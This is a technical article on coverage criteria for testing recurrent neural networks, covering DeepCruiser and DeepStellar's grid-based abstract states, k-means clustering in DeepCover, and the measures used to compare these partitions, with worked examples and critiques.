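# Abstract-state and transition coverage for recurrent neural networks

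## Recurrent networks and the idea of test coverage

Abstract-state coverage and transition coverage measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as speech or text, one piece at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. To measure coverage, a tester first runs the trained network on its training data and sorts the resulting hidden states into a finite number of groups, called abstract states. A test suite's score is the share of these abstract states, or of the transitions between them, that its inputs reach. Du, Xie and colleagues proposed the first measures of this kind in *DeepCruiser* (2018), when recurrent networks dominated commercial speech and language software, and revised them in *DeepStellar* (2019).

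### Coverage in ordinary software

Testers cannot run a program on every possible input, so they need another way to judge whether a test suite has exercised enough of it. They usually measure coverage, the fraction of the program's parts that the tests reach. Statement coverage counts individual statements, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each conditional.

A routine might read a price, subtract ten percent if the customer is a member, and print the result. One test with a member runs every statement but only one of the two branches, so statement coverage is 100% and branch coverage is 50%. Any fault on the path for non-members would go undetected.

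Some systems are easier to describe as a state machine, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. A turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and four transitions. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile and leaves an unlocked one unlocked, while a push locks an unlocked turnstile and leaves a locked one locked. If the turnstile starts locked, a test that inserts one coin visits both states but covers only one of the four transitions, so covering every state does not guarantee covering every transition. The sequence coin, coin, push, push covers all four. *Test Analysis and Design*, a set of study notes for software testers, lists both state coverage and transition coverage and adds that covering every valid transition also covers every state.

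Low coverage means that some part of the system has never run under test. High coverage is much weaker evidence, because tests can run faulty code and still pass. Suppose the discount routine wrongly subtracts a flat 10 instead of ten percent. Two tests, in which a member and a non-member each buy something for 100, reach full branch coverage, and both pass. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) describes how safety standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft still call for structural coverage of conventional code, with criteria that depend on how critical the component is.

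Code coverage does not carry over directly to neural networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input ran 100% of the code in most of the networks tested. A network's code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions that every input passes through, and what the network has learned is stored in its weights. A coverage measure for networks therefore needs to track something other than which parts of the code have run.

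### The recurrent step

For a recurrent network, the natural place to look for those parts is the hidden state. Du and colleagues write one step of the network as

$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), \qquad s_0 = 0.$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $s_i$ is the hidden state before the network reads $x_i$, $y_i$ is the output at that step, and $s_{i+1}$ is the state passed to the next step. The function $f$ is the same at every step, and the initial state is a vector of zeros. In the simplest design, the new state is $\tanh(W s_i + U x_i + b)$, where training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$.

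An input of $N$ pieces thus produces a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, called the trace of the input. Two recordings that begin with the same sounds have the same trace up to the point where the sounds differ. Every coverage measure in this family is computed from traces.

The simple design is hard to train on long sequences. Training works out how much each weight contributed to an error by passing a derivative, the gradient, backwards through the steps, and each step multiplies it by roughly the same factor. A factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size after a hundred steps; a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Long short-term memory (LSTM) layers and gated recurrent units (GRU) exist to deal with this. An LSTM layer carries two vectors instead of one, an output vector and a memory $c$, and updates the memory by

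$$c_{i+1} = g_{\text{keep}} \odot c_i + g_{\text{write}} \odot \tilde{c}_i ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\tilde{c}_i$ is new content that the layer computes from the current input and its previous output. The two $g$ vectors are gates: numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes afresh at each step. Where the first gate is near 1, the old memory passes through almost unchanged, and so does the gradient on its way back. A third gate controls how much of the memory appears in the output vector. A GRU gets a similar effect with a single vector and two gates.

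Both kinds of layer still fit the equation for the recurrent step, provided that $s_i$ stands for everything the layer carries forward.

### Why neuron coverage fits badly

Pei and colleagues had already proposed a list of parts for neural networks in general, namely the neurons. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a threshold, and

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of covered neurons}}{\text{number of neurons in the network}}.$$

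The one random input that ran all the code typically covered less than 10% of the neurons, so a test suite has room to improve on neuron coverage. The case for improving it rests on the assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers.

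*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) extended neuron coverage to recurrent networks by unrolling them, which means writing out one copy of the network for each step of the input and treating the copies as successive layers of a network without loops. It then counted each neuron in each copy as a separate neuron.

Coverage is measured as a fraction of a total, but the number of neurons in an unrolled recurrent network depends on the length of the input. A speech recogniser with 2,048 recurrent neurons unrolls into 204,800 neuron copies for a recording of 100 steps and 614,400 for one of 300 steps, so a test suite that contains both has no single total. A tester could use the total for the longest recording, but then the shorter ones could never reach the later copies, however varied they were.

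As Du and colleagues point out, the copies in an unrolled recurrent network also lack the fixed roles that layers have in an image classifier, where an early layer picks out edges in every image and a later one picks out shapes. Step 50 may fall in the middle of a vowel in one recording and in a pause in the next. Adding half a second of silence to the start of a recording moves every sound to later copies, so many neurons there count as newly covered although the network has done little that is new.

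One could skip the unrolling and count each neuron as covered if it fires at any step. The denominator would then no longer depend on the sequence length, but the measure would ignore the order of events, which recurrent networks are designed to process.

A further weakness of neuron coverage, which affects networks of every kind, is that it considers neurons one at a time and does not record which ones fire together. An example in *DeepXplore* happens to illustrate this. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron fire together, a combination that ordinary test images rarely contain. A photograph of a face and a photograph of a red car would cover both neurons without the test set including a clown.

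Tian and colleagues also had difficulty raising neuron coverage in an LSTM by altering its input images. One of the models they tested was Chauffeur, a steering model for self-driving cars in which a convolutional network (CNN) extracts features from each camera frame and an LSTM computes the steering angle from the last 100 frames. They altered 1,000 images in seven ways, including blurring, rotation and changes of brightness, and compared the sets of neurons that different alterations of the same image activated. They measured the difference by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The median distance was 0.53 for the CNN and 0.002 for the LSTM. Rotating an image raised neuron coverage over the original image by 134% in the CNN and by 0.39% in the LSTM. Tian and colleagues attributed this to the states the LSTM keeps from earlier inputs and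 left the problem for future work.

Du and colleagues read the result as a sign that criteria for networks without loops may not suit recurrent ones. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one LSTM at one threshold (0.2), and it could mean either that the measure misses changes in the LSTM or that the LSTM barely changes. The arguments about length and the shifting role of each layer are stronger because they don't depend on the experiment.

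*DeepCruiser* and *DeepStellar* measure coverage over whole hidden states instead of single neurons. A grid divides the possible hidden states into finitely many abstract states, so the network, like the turnstile, has states to visit and transitions to make. The list of states and transitions to cover no longer depends on the length of the input, because a longer recording only makes more transitions among the same abstract states. As before, the count is informative only if hidden states in the same grid cell also lead to similar behaviour.

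### What counts as an error

To test whether coverage helps find faults, an experimenter needs inputs that the network gets wrong. Much of the evidence uses adversarial samples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network err. For example, a recording may sound unchanged to a listener, while the speech recogniser transcribes it as a command the attacker chose. Du and colleagues made such recordings for *DeepStellar*, targeting 11 commands.

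For a classifier of digits an error is all or nothing, since the network either names the right digit or does not. A transcript can be wrong by degrees. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER),

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}},$$

where the numerator is the smallest number of word changes that turns one transcript into the other. If a speaker says "this book is about science" and the network writes "this book is about silence", one word in five is wrong and the WER is 20%. Dropping "about" as well would make it 40%. Because insertions count, a transcript with a lot of invented words can score above 100%. The measure also weighs all words alike, so confusing "science" with "silence" costs no more than writing "the book" for "this book".

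### From DeepCruiser to DeepStellar

*DeepCruiser*, a preprint from December 2018, tested a single network, a speech recogniser. It defined two coverage criteria on states and three on transitions. Two of the transition criteria also considered which inputs the network had received in each state. For these, Du and colleagues modelled the network as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each transition depends on the current state and input.

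In June 2019, Huang, Sun and colleagues introduced *testRNN* as the first coverage-guided testing tool for LSTM networks, although *DeepCruiser* had made a similar claim for recurrent networks half a year earlier. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), *testRNN*'s criteria measure the values of the LSTM's gates, the size of the change in a single step, and patterns over time, and unlike *DeepCruiser*'s, they use no map of abstract states.

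*DeepStellar* followed in August 2019 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, in Tallinn. *DeepCruiser*'s six authors all worked on it. *DeepStellar* dropped the inputs from the model, which left a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. It replaced the two criteria that depended on inputs with weighted versions of state and transition coverage, and expanded the experiments from one network to four.

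| Network | Task | Recurrent layer | Numbers in the state vector | Trainable parameters | Result on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | speech to text | bidirectional LSTM | 4,096 | 122,740,765 | – |
| DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | speech to text | LSTM | 2,048 | 47,228,957 | 11% WER |
| MNIST-LSTM | handwritten digits | LSTM | 128 | 81,674 | 98.66% accuracy |
| MNIST-GRU | handwritten digits | GRU | 128 | 61,578 | 98.61% accuracy |

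DeepSpeech is an open-source speech recogniser from Mozilla, and version 0.3.0 is the network that *DeepCruiser* had used. The figure of 11 that *DeepStellar* lists for this version under accuracy is its word error rate on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud, as Du and colleagues had explained in *DeepCruiser*. The older version, 0.1.1, is bidirectional. One LSTM reads the recording forwards and another reads it backwards, each with a state of 2,048 numbers, so the combined state at any step reflects both earlier and later parts of the recording.

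MNIST is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. A network can read an image as a sequence of rows, and the parameter counts show that these two networks did. An LSTM layer with 128 units that receives 28 numbers per step has $4 \times 128 \times (28 + 128 + 1) = 80,384$ parameters. A final layer that classifies the ten digits adds 1,290, which gives exactly the 81,674 in the table. The GRU's total also matches exactly, using three sets of weights instead of the LSTM's four.

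An LSTM layer with 128 units passes two vectors of 128 numbers each from one step to the next, but the state vector in the study has only 128 numbers. It therefore holds half of what the layer passes on, so two steps with identical recorded states can continue differently on the same input. The GRU does not have this problem because it passes on a single vector.

The digit networks are also easier to unroll than the speech networks. Every image has 28 rows, so every trace has the same number of steps and unrolls into the same number of layers. The objection about varying length applies only to the two DeepSpeech models.

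## Dividing the hidden states with a grid

The grid is older than coverage testing for neural networks. Du and colleagues credit it to Omlin and Giles, who used it in 1996 to extract rules from small recurrent networks that had learned to accept or reject strings of symbols according to a grammar. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each recurrent neuron into $q$ equal intervals. This divided the space of hidden states into boxes, and they treated each box as one state of a finite state machine. Starting from the box that held the initial state, they fed the network every possible symbol, noted which box it moved to, and repeated this from each new box until they found no more. They started with $q = 2$ and increased $q$ until the resulting machine classified the training strings correctly.

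This procedure does not work for a speech recogniser. Three neurons with two intervals each give $2^3 = 8$ boxes, but the 2,048 numbers in DeepSpeech 0.3.0's state vector would give $2^{2048}$, a number with 617 digits. It is also impossible to try every input at each step, because a slice of sound is a list of real numbers rather than one of a few symbols. Du and colleagues therefore reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before dividing the space into boxes, and record only the states that the training data produces.

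### Recording the traces

The tester first profiles the trained network by running it on its training data, with the weights fixed, and saving the hidden state at every step. Du and colleagues use training data because it best reflects what the network has learned.

For *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues ran 193,284 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, through both speech recognisers, and all 60,000 MNIST training images through both digit networks. Each image took 28 steps, so each digit network produced about 1.7 million state vectors, containing 215 million numbers in total.

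Speech takes far more storage. For *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues profiled only a random 20% of the training data because their computing resources were limited, but still collected roughly 44 million hidden states, or about 90 billion numbers. At eight bytes per number, these take up 720 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the server the group used for *DeepStellar*.

Profiling only part of the training data can miss states that the network learned to use, as *DeepCruiser* acknowledges. The use of Common Voice in *DeepStellar* raises a similar problem. According to *DeepCruiser*, DeepSpeech 0.3.0 was trained on Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech and an early version of Common Voice. Fisher and Switchboard consist of telephone conversations. If only telephone speech produces certain hidden states, a profile based on Common Voice alone will wrongly mark those states as never visited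 in training.

With an LSTM, the tester must also choose whether to save the memory vector or the output vector. Du and colleagues do not specify which they used in *DeepCruiser* or *DeepStellar*, and the sizes they report fit either vector, since each has one number per unit.

The choice between dividing outputs and dividing memories can change the result. An LSTM unit's output is its memory, passed through $\tanh$ and multiplied by the output gate. A memory of 2 with the gate at 0.1 gives an output of about 0.10, and so does a memory of 0.1 with the gate at 0.97. A grid over memories could separate these two cases, but a grid over outputs would not. Someone repeating the study could therefore get different abstract states from the same network and the same recordings. Joining the two vectors would avoid the choice but double the amount of data.

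### Keeping a few directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces each vector to a few numbers, its coordinates along the directions in which the recorded states differ most. The first component is the direction of largest variance, the second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The components are the eigenvectors of the states' covariance matrix, in decreasing order of eigenvalue, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

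If $\mu$ is the mean of the state vectors and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the first $k$ components, each of length 1, then a hidden state $s$ becomes the $k$ numbers

$$z^d = v_d \cdot (s - \mu), \qquad d = 1, \dots, k.$$

With $k = 3$, the 90 billion numbers from *DeepCruiser* shrink to about 132 million. For the speech networks in *DeepStellar*, Du and colleagues computed the components from a random 20% of the state vectors and used them to project the rest. For the digit networks, they used every vector. Sampling probably does little harm at this stage, because variances computed from millions of vectors change little when a random 80% are left out.

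A more serious worry is that PCA ranks directions by variance rather than by their effect on the network's behavior, which is what matters for testing. For example, a network that reads film reviews might have a hidden state of two numbers. The first tracks the position in the sentence and is spread evenly between −0.9 and 0.9. The second is 0.1 when the wording so far is positive and −0.1 when it is negative, each half the time and regardless of position. The verdict depends only on the second number. The variances are 0.27 and 0.01, so PCA with $k = 1$ keeps only the first number, which preserves 96% of the variance but loses everything that affects the verdict. Fixing this requires a larger $k$, because however finely the remaining axis is cut, every interval would still mix positive and negative reviews.

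Du and colleagues kept two, three or six components out of as many as 4,096, and they do not report what share of the variance these explain. They do give one example in which the projection preserves a relevant difference. When plotted on three components, the traces of two recordings, "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature", clearly differ in their later parts. After cutting each axis into five intervals, they divided the number of abstract states visited by both recordings by the number visited by at least one, and got 0.71.

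This shows that three components can change when a word changes. However, "science" and "literature" sound very different, so almost any direction that varies with sound might separate them. Two recordings that sound nearly alike but produce different transcripts would be a harder test.

### Cutting the axes

After the projection, the tester finds the smallest and largest value on each axis, $lb_d$ and $ub_d$, and cuts the range between them into $m$ equal intervals. Interval $i$ on axis $d$ is

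$$e_i^d = \left[\, lb_d + i \cdot \frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m},\;\; lb_d + (i+1) \cdot \frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m} \,\right], \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1.$$

To place a hidden state in the grid, a program computes one index per axis,

$$I^d = \left\lfloor m \cdot \frac{z^d - lb_d}{ub_d - lb_d} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the largest value, $ub_d$, goes into the last interval. The $k$ indices together identify a cell, and all hidden states in the same cell belong to the same abstract state.

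The configuration $(k, m)$ has $m^k$ cells, so (3, 10) has 1,000 and (6, 40) has about 4.1 billion. The program can store only the cells that contain at least one recorded state, adding each cell when a state first falls in it.

The tester chooses $k$ and $m$. Omlin and Giles could check whether their boxes were small enough by comparing the answers of the machine they built with the training data. A coverage grid produces no answers, so the tester can't check it this way. Du and colleagues tried 13 configurations in *DeepStellar*, and the results depend heavily on the configuration.

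They measure how far apart two abstract states $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{s}'$ are by adding up the differences between their indices:

$$\text{Dist}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \sum_{d=1}^{k} \left| I^d(\hat{s}) - I^d(\hat{s}') \right|.$$

The distance between two cells is the number of steps between neighbouring cells needed to get from one to the other, with no diagonal steps. In a two-dimensional grid, cells that share a side are at distance 1, and cells that touch only at a corner are at distance 2.

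Grid distance only roughly approximates the distance between hidden states, partly because interval widths differ between axes. If the recorded states span 40 units on the first axis and 4 on the third, dividing each axis into ten intervals makes each interval 4 units wide on the first and 0.4 on the third. Moving one interval along the first axis can then change the hidden state as much as moving ten along the third.

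A test input can also produce a hidden state outside the range that the training data covered. Du and colleagues note that their distance extends beyond these bounds but do not explain how. One natural way is to continue with intervals of the same width, so that a value just below $lb_d$ gets index −1 and a value just above $ub_d$ gets index $m$.

### A worked example

Suppose that $k = 2$ and $m = 4$, and that the training data consists of four sequences, A to D, each with three steps. Both axes run from 0 to 4, so every interval is 1 wide. All traces start from the zero vector, which the projection maps to (0, 0) in this example. A cell's name gives its index on the first axis and then its index on the second, so cell 21 covers values from 2 to 3 on the first axis and from 1 to 2 on the second. A value on the edge between two intervals belongs to the higher one.

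| Trace | Projected hidden states | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (1.4, 0.6), (1.7, 1.2), (2.5, 1.9) | 00, 10, 11, 21 |
| B | (0, 0), (1.1, 0.4), (1.6, 0.8), (1.5, 1.5) | 00, 10, 10, 11 |
| C | (0, 0), (0.6, 1.3), (1.2, 1.1), (2.8, 1.4) | 00, 01, 11, 21 |
| D | (0, 0), (1.3, 0.9), (2.2, 1.8), (4, 4) | 00, 10, 21, 33 |

The training data visits 6 of the 16 cells: 00, 10, 01, 11, 21 and 33. Cell 33 is at distance $|3 - 2| + |3 - 1| = 3$ from cell 21, the nearest other visited cell.

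Any partition into cells with sharp borders separates some hidden states that are close together. In trace B, the states (1.1, 0.4) and (1.6, 0.8) are 0.64 apart and are both in cell 10. The state (1.2, 1.1) in trace C is closer to (1.6, 0.8), at a distance of 0.5, but it is in cell 11.

The last state of trace D has a much larger effect because it lies far from all the others and alone sets the upper bound on both axes. Without it, the upper bounds would be 2.8 and 1.9, and the intervals would be 0.7 and 0.475 wide. The other 12 distinct points, which now fall in five cells, would spread over ten. If trace D had ended at (40, 40), each interval would be 10 wide and all the other points would fall in cell 00.

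A single unusual recording can thus make the whole grid coarser, and a larger profile is more likely to include one. The effect also depends on which LSTM vector the tester saved. Every number in the output vector lies between −1 and 1, which limits the range of the projected outputs. A number in the memory can grow by almost 1 at every step while the gates stay open, so it could end up much further from zero in a long recording. A tester could reduce the effect of unusual recordings by setting the bounds at, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, but would then need a rule for the training states outside them.

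### More states than cells

The coarsest grid in *DeepStellar* is (2, 5), which has $5^2 = 25$ cells. However, Du and colleagues report 26 and 27 abstract states for the two speech networks and 28 for each digit network, without explaining why the counts exceed 25.

The handling of edges may account for some of the surplus. Du and colleagues define every interval as closed at both ends, so a value on an edge belongs to two intervals and a program has to choose one. A program that always rounds down gives the largest value on each axis the index 5, although the last interval has the index 4. If different states hold the largest values on the two axes, this creates two extra cells, for a total of 27. A total of 28 would need another source, such as a separate state for the start of every trace.

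Three extra states affect the scores at this setting, though they would hardly matter in a grid with thousands of cells. In *DeepStellar*'s coverage experiment on MNIST-LSTM, 100 test images reached 24 of the 28 abstract states (85.7%). Adding 10,000 adversarial samples did not raise the figure, possibly because almost no test input can enter the extra states. In that case, a score of 100% would be unattainable for reasons unrelated to test quality.

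### Why a grid and not clusters

Clustering methods, unlike equal intervals, take account of where the hidden states bunch together. The best known, k-means, assigns each hidden state to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats. Other researchers had already used it to extract state machines from recurrent networks. Du and colleagues decided against it mainly because of the computation it requires. They argue that networks for speech and language have too many hidden states for k-means, whereas intervals are quick to compute and easy to make finer or coarser.

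Dividing the states with a grid takes far less computation than clustering them with k-means. A straightforward version of k-means computes 44 billion distances per round to sort the 44 million states from *DeepCruiser* into 1,000 clusters, and it usually needs many rounds. A (3, 10) grid needs one pass through the projected data to find the bounds and another to compute three indices per state. A tester who changes $m$ repeats only the second pass, but one who changes the number of clusters has to run k-means again.

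Much of the reduction in computation, however, comes from PCA. In *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a short 2019 paper on the *DeepStellar* software, Du, Xie and colleagues list earlier regular grids among the methods that do not scale to large networks, and say that PCA reduces the computation their own abstraction needs. A tester could also apply PCA before k-means. Each distance would then involve 3 numbers instead of 2,048, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of nearly 700. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to reduce the vectors first, but a weaker one for preferring a grid afterwards. Du and colleagues did not compare grids with k-means in an experiment.

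Another advantage of the grid is that it includes cells that no training state occupies. In the worked example, a test input that reaches (3.5, 0.5) lands in cell 30, which the training data never visited and which is at distance 2 from cell 21. Ordinary k-means would assign the same point to the nearest cluster, however far away, so the tester couldn't tell from the assignment that the network had entered a region not visited in training.

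## Clustering the hidden states instead

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) still use k-means, but add a rule for test inputs that fall far from the training data. They argue that a fixed grid over principal components can miss patterns in the hidden states, and that abstract states should follow the distribution of the hidden states.

After profiling the network on the whole training set, they pass all the saved vectors to k-means. Each resulting cluster is one abstract state.

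### Cells that follow the data

Traces A to D from the grid example show the difference. With four clusters, k-means can end with this division:

| Cluster | Centre | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | the starting states of all four traces |
| 2 | (1.3, 0.98) | the eight states between clusters 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (2.5, 1.7) | (2.2, 1.8), (2.5, 1.9), (2.8, 1.4) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | the last state of trace D |

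The states (1.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.1) are now in the same cluster. They are only 0.5 apart, but a cell border separated them in the grid. The outlier at the end of trace D also does less damage. It takes up a whole cluster, but if it were at (40, 40), the other three clusters could stay unchanged, while the grid would put all their points in a single cell.

With clustering, however, the tester can no longer use grid distance. Clusters have no indices to subtract, so there is no equivalent of being two cells away from the nearest visited cell.

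K-means needs more computation as the number of clusters grows, but this hardly matters on Golshanrad and Faghih's networks. The MNIST training images give 1.68 million vectors of only 64 numbers each, so with 25 clusters k-means computes 42 million distances per round. Golshanrad and Faghih did not try k-means on a speech recogniser of the size that led Du and colleagues to reject the method.

The tester also has to choose the number of clusters in advance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) explains that when this number is too small, k-means puts hidden states that should be separate in one cluster, and the same input then leads from that cluster to different successors.

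All this assumes that hidden states cluster according to what the network is doing. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 1,350 networks in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They trained the networks on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite state machine can recognise, so they knew the correct machine in each case. They ran each network and its machine on the same strings, labelled each hidden state with the machine's corresponding state, and checked whether clusters mixed different labels. For LSTMs, they joined the output and memory vectors and treated the result as the hidden state. In most of the cases they examined, the clusters matched the machine's states.

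A good clustering may need more clusters than the machine has states. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand to imitate a machine, and the hidden states of these networks form one cluster for each combination of machine state and input symbol. A network imitating the turnstile, which has two states and two inputs, would have four clusters.

The result is encouraging for clustering, but a regular language has a finite set of states to find, and spoken English may not have one. Muškardin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zeng and Smyth, who found that the clusters became unstable as the sequences got longer.

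### A radius for unfamiliar states

To tell when a test vector is unfamiliar, Golshanrad and Faghih give each cluster at the margin of the data a maximum radius,

$$r = \max_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the cluster's centre to its border with the $i$-th neighbouring cluster. In k-means that border runs halfway between the two centres. If a test vector's nearest centre is more than $r$ away, the vector starts a new abstract state.

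In the example, cluster 3 borders the other three clusters. Halving the distances from its centre to theirs gives 1.51, 0.70 and 1.37, and its radius is the largest of these, 1.51. The test point (3.5, 0.5), which fell in an unvisited cell of the grid, is 1.56 from the centre of cluster 3. This is just outside the radius, so the point becomes a new state.

Taking the largest $d_i$ brings back the problem of outliers. If trace D ended at (40, 40), the radius of cluster 3 would jump to 26.8, and the same test point would count as familiar. Using the smallest $d_i$, or the distance to the cluster's own farthest training vector, would avoid this problem.

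The rule may be even laxer in practice. In a space of 64 dimensions, 25 clusters will almost always all border one another. Each cluster's radius is then half the distance from its centre to the farthest of the other 24 centres, so a test vector can be far from a cluster's centre and still not count as new.

### Gaussian mixtures

K-means looks only at the distance to each centre. It works well when clusters are round and similar in spread, as scikit-learn's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* explains, and that page shows Gaussian mixtures as the alternative for stretched or unequal clusters. A Gaussian mixture describes the hidden states by a density

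$$p(s) = \sum_j w_j \, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j),$$

in which every cluster $j$ has its own weight $w_j$, centre $\mu_j$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, so a cluster can be long and thin. The extra freedom costs parameters. With 64 numbers per hidden state, each full covariance matrix adds 2,080 values to estimate, and with 2,048 it adds about 2.1 million.

*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used Gaussian mixtures to trace a network's errors back to its training data, and *DeepSeer* (2023) used them to draw diagrams of networks that classify text. *DeepSeer* gives two reasons for abandoning the grid. The number of possible cells grows as $m^k$, and test vectors can fall outside the intervals and produce unknown states. The second reason applies to diagrams but not to coverage, because unknown states are among the more useful things a tester can find. A tester could use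 a mixture and still detect them by treating a hidden state $s$ as new when its density $p(s)$ under the mixture is very low.

### Four measures of a partition

Golshanrad and Faghih defined four measures to compare their clusters with the grid. All four use only the final state for each training input (the hidden state after its last step) and the label the network gives that input, whether or not the label is correct.

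Suppose that there are $N$ training inputs and $L$ labels, that $n_{i,l}$ of the inputs end in abstract state $i$ with label $l$, and that $F$ abstract states contain at least one final state. Then

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_l n_{i,l}, \qquad \text{Richness} = \frac{N}{F},$$

$$\text{Goodness} = \text{Purity}^{10} \times \text{Richness}, \qquad \text{Scale} = \frac{F}{L}.$$

Purity is the share of inputs whose label is the most common one in the abstract state they end in. Richness is the average number of inputs per occupied state. Scale should be close to 1, and a value below 1 means there are too few occupied states to tell the labels apart.

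For example, a network might classify four film reviews as positive and four as negative. Three positive reviews end in state 1, one positive and three negative reviews end in state 2, the last negative review ends in state 3, and none ends in state 4. Purity is $(3 + 3 + 1)/8 = 0.875$, Richness is $8/3 \approx 2.67$, Scale is $3/2 = 1.5$, and Goodness is $0.875^{10} \times 2.67 \approx 0.70$. Moving the one positive review from state 2 to state 1 would raise Purity to 1 and Goodness to 2.67, almost four times its previous value.

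If every review has its own abstract state, Purity, Richness and Goodness are all 1. This Goodness is higher than the original partition's 0.70, even though the new partition groups nothing. Purity is an old measure of clusterings, and Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* warns that a high value is easy to get with many clusters. Richness is meant to counteract this.

The product of Richness and Scale is always $N/L$, so on a given dataset one determines the other. Goodness can't exceed $N/L$ unless there are fewer occupied states than labels. The practical ceiling for the MNIST training set is therefore about 6,000, and Goodness scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

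### Clusters against the grid

Golshanrad and Faghih trained LSTM, GRU and simple recurrent networks on MNIST and on Mini Speech Commands, which contains one-second recordings of eight words such as "stop" and "left". They dropped the simple recurrent network for speech because its accuracy was poor. The other networks were over 95% accurate.

They also tried a grid that replaces PCA with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA looks for directions $v$ that separate labelled groups, by maximising

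$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v},$$

where $S_B$ measures the scatter between the groups' means and $S_W$ the scatter within the groups. Golshanrad and Faghih fitted it to the final states, grouped by predicted label, and projected all other hidden states with the same directions. In the earlier example of a network whose verdict depends on a direction of small variance, LDA would keep exactly the direction that PCA throws away. It needs class labels, though, and yields at most $L - 1$ directions, which is nine for the digits and seven for the spoken words.

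Each entry below lists the number of abstract states, Purity and Goodness.

| Network | Grid with PCA | Grid with LDA | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSTM | 655; 76%; 10.7 | 496; 90%; 183.6 | 25; 93%; 1,236.7 |
| MNIST, simple | 21; 49%; 3.4 | 54; 81%; 147.6 | 100; 94%; 489 |
| MNIST, GRU | 7; 19%; 0 | 61; 78%; 153 | 25; 97%; 2,267.6 |
| Speech, LSTM | 187,660; 99%; 1.2 | 521; 89%; 16.5 | 25; 93%; 129 |
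| Speech, GRU | 14; 36%; 0.05 | 1,324; 99%; 26.8 | 15; 98%; 337 |

K-means has the highest Goodness in every row. A grid sometimes has higher Purity, but in those rows it uses dozens or thousands of times as many states. The clearest comparison may be with LDA on the MNIST GRU, where k-means reaches a Purity 19 points higher with fewer than half as many states. Clusters seem to sort final states by label more efficiently.

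It is harder to say how much of this is due to clustering. On the MNIST LSTM, changing only the projection from PCA to LDA raises the grid's Purity from 76% to 90%, most of the way to the clusters' 93%. Golshanrad and Faghih also describe their own method inconsistently. In one sentence they write that *DeepCover* uses LDA, but in the rest of the description they apply k-means directly to the hidden states. If the clustering did use LDA, the middle column is the fair comparison.

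The PCA grids are odd baselines. Golshanrad and Faghih say they tuned every method with their own measures, and they report the number of states for each grid but not $k$ and $m$. The MNIST GRU grid has seven cells, only four of which contain final states. Four cells can have at most four majority labels, and the ten digits are roughly equally common, so Purity could not have risen much above 40% wherever the cells were placed. The grid's Goodness, which the table rounds to 0, is about 0.0009. A grid fine enough to give every image its own cell would score 1, so the seven-cell grid cannot be the best one by Goodness. Either the search covered few settings or they chose the grid on some other basis.

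On the speech LSTM, the tuning went to the other extreme. Multiplying Richness by the number of occupied states gives about 6,400 recordings in the profile, a tenth of the 65,000 that Golshanrad and Faghih report for the dataset. These recordings end in about 4,500 cells, an average of 1.4 per cell, so a Purity of 99% is almost automatic.

Du and colleagues' own grids for MNIST had between 28 and 215,680 abstract states. They generated tests with the (3, 10) grids, which had 632 states for the LSTM and 606 for the GRU. The 655-cell grid is close to those in size. The seven-cell grid is a quarter the size of their coarsest, and the 187,660-cell grid is about 300 times as large as the ones they used to generate tests.

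More fundamentally, a partition can score well on these measures and still be of little use for coverage. The ideal partition has a Purity of 1 and a Scale of 1, with one final abstract state for each label, so ten correctly classified images, one of each digit, would reach every final state. Even with 25 clusters, a test suite has little room to improve its coverage, much as with *DeepStellar*'s 28-state grid.

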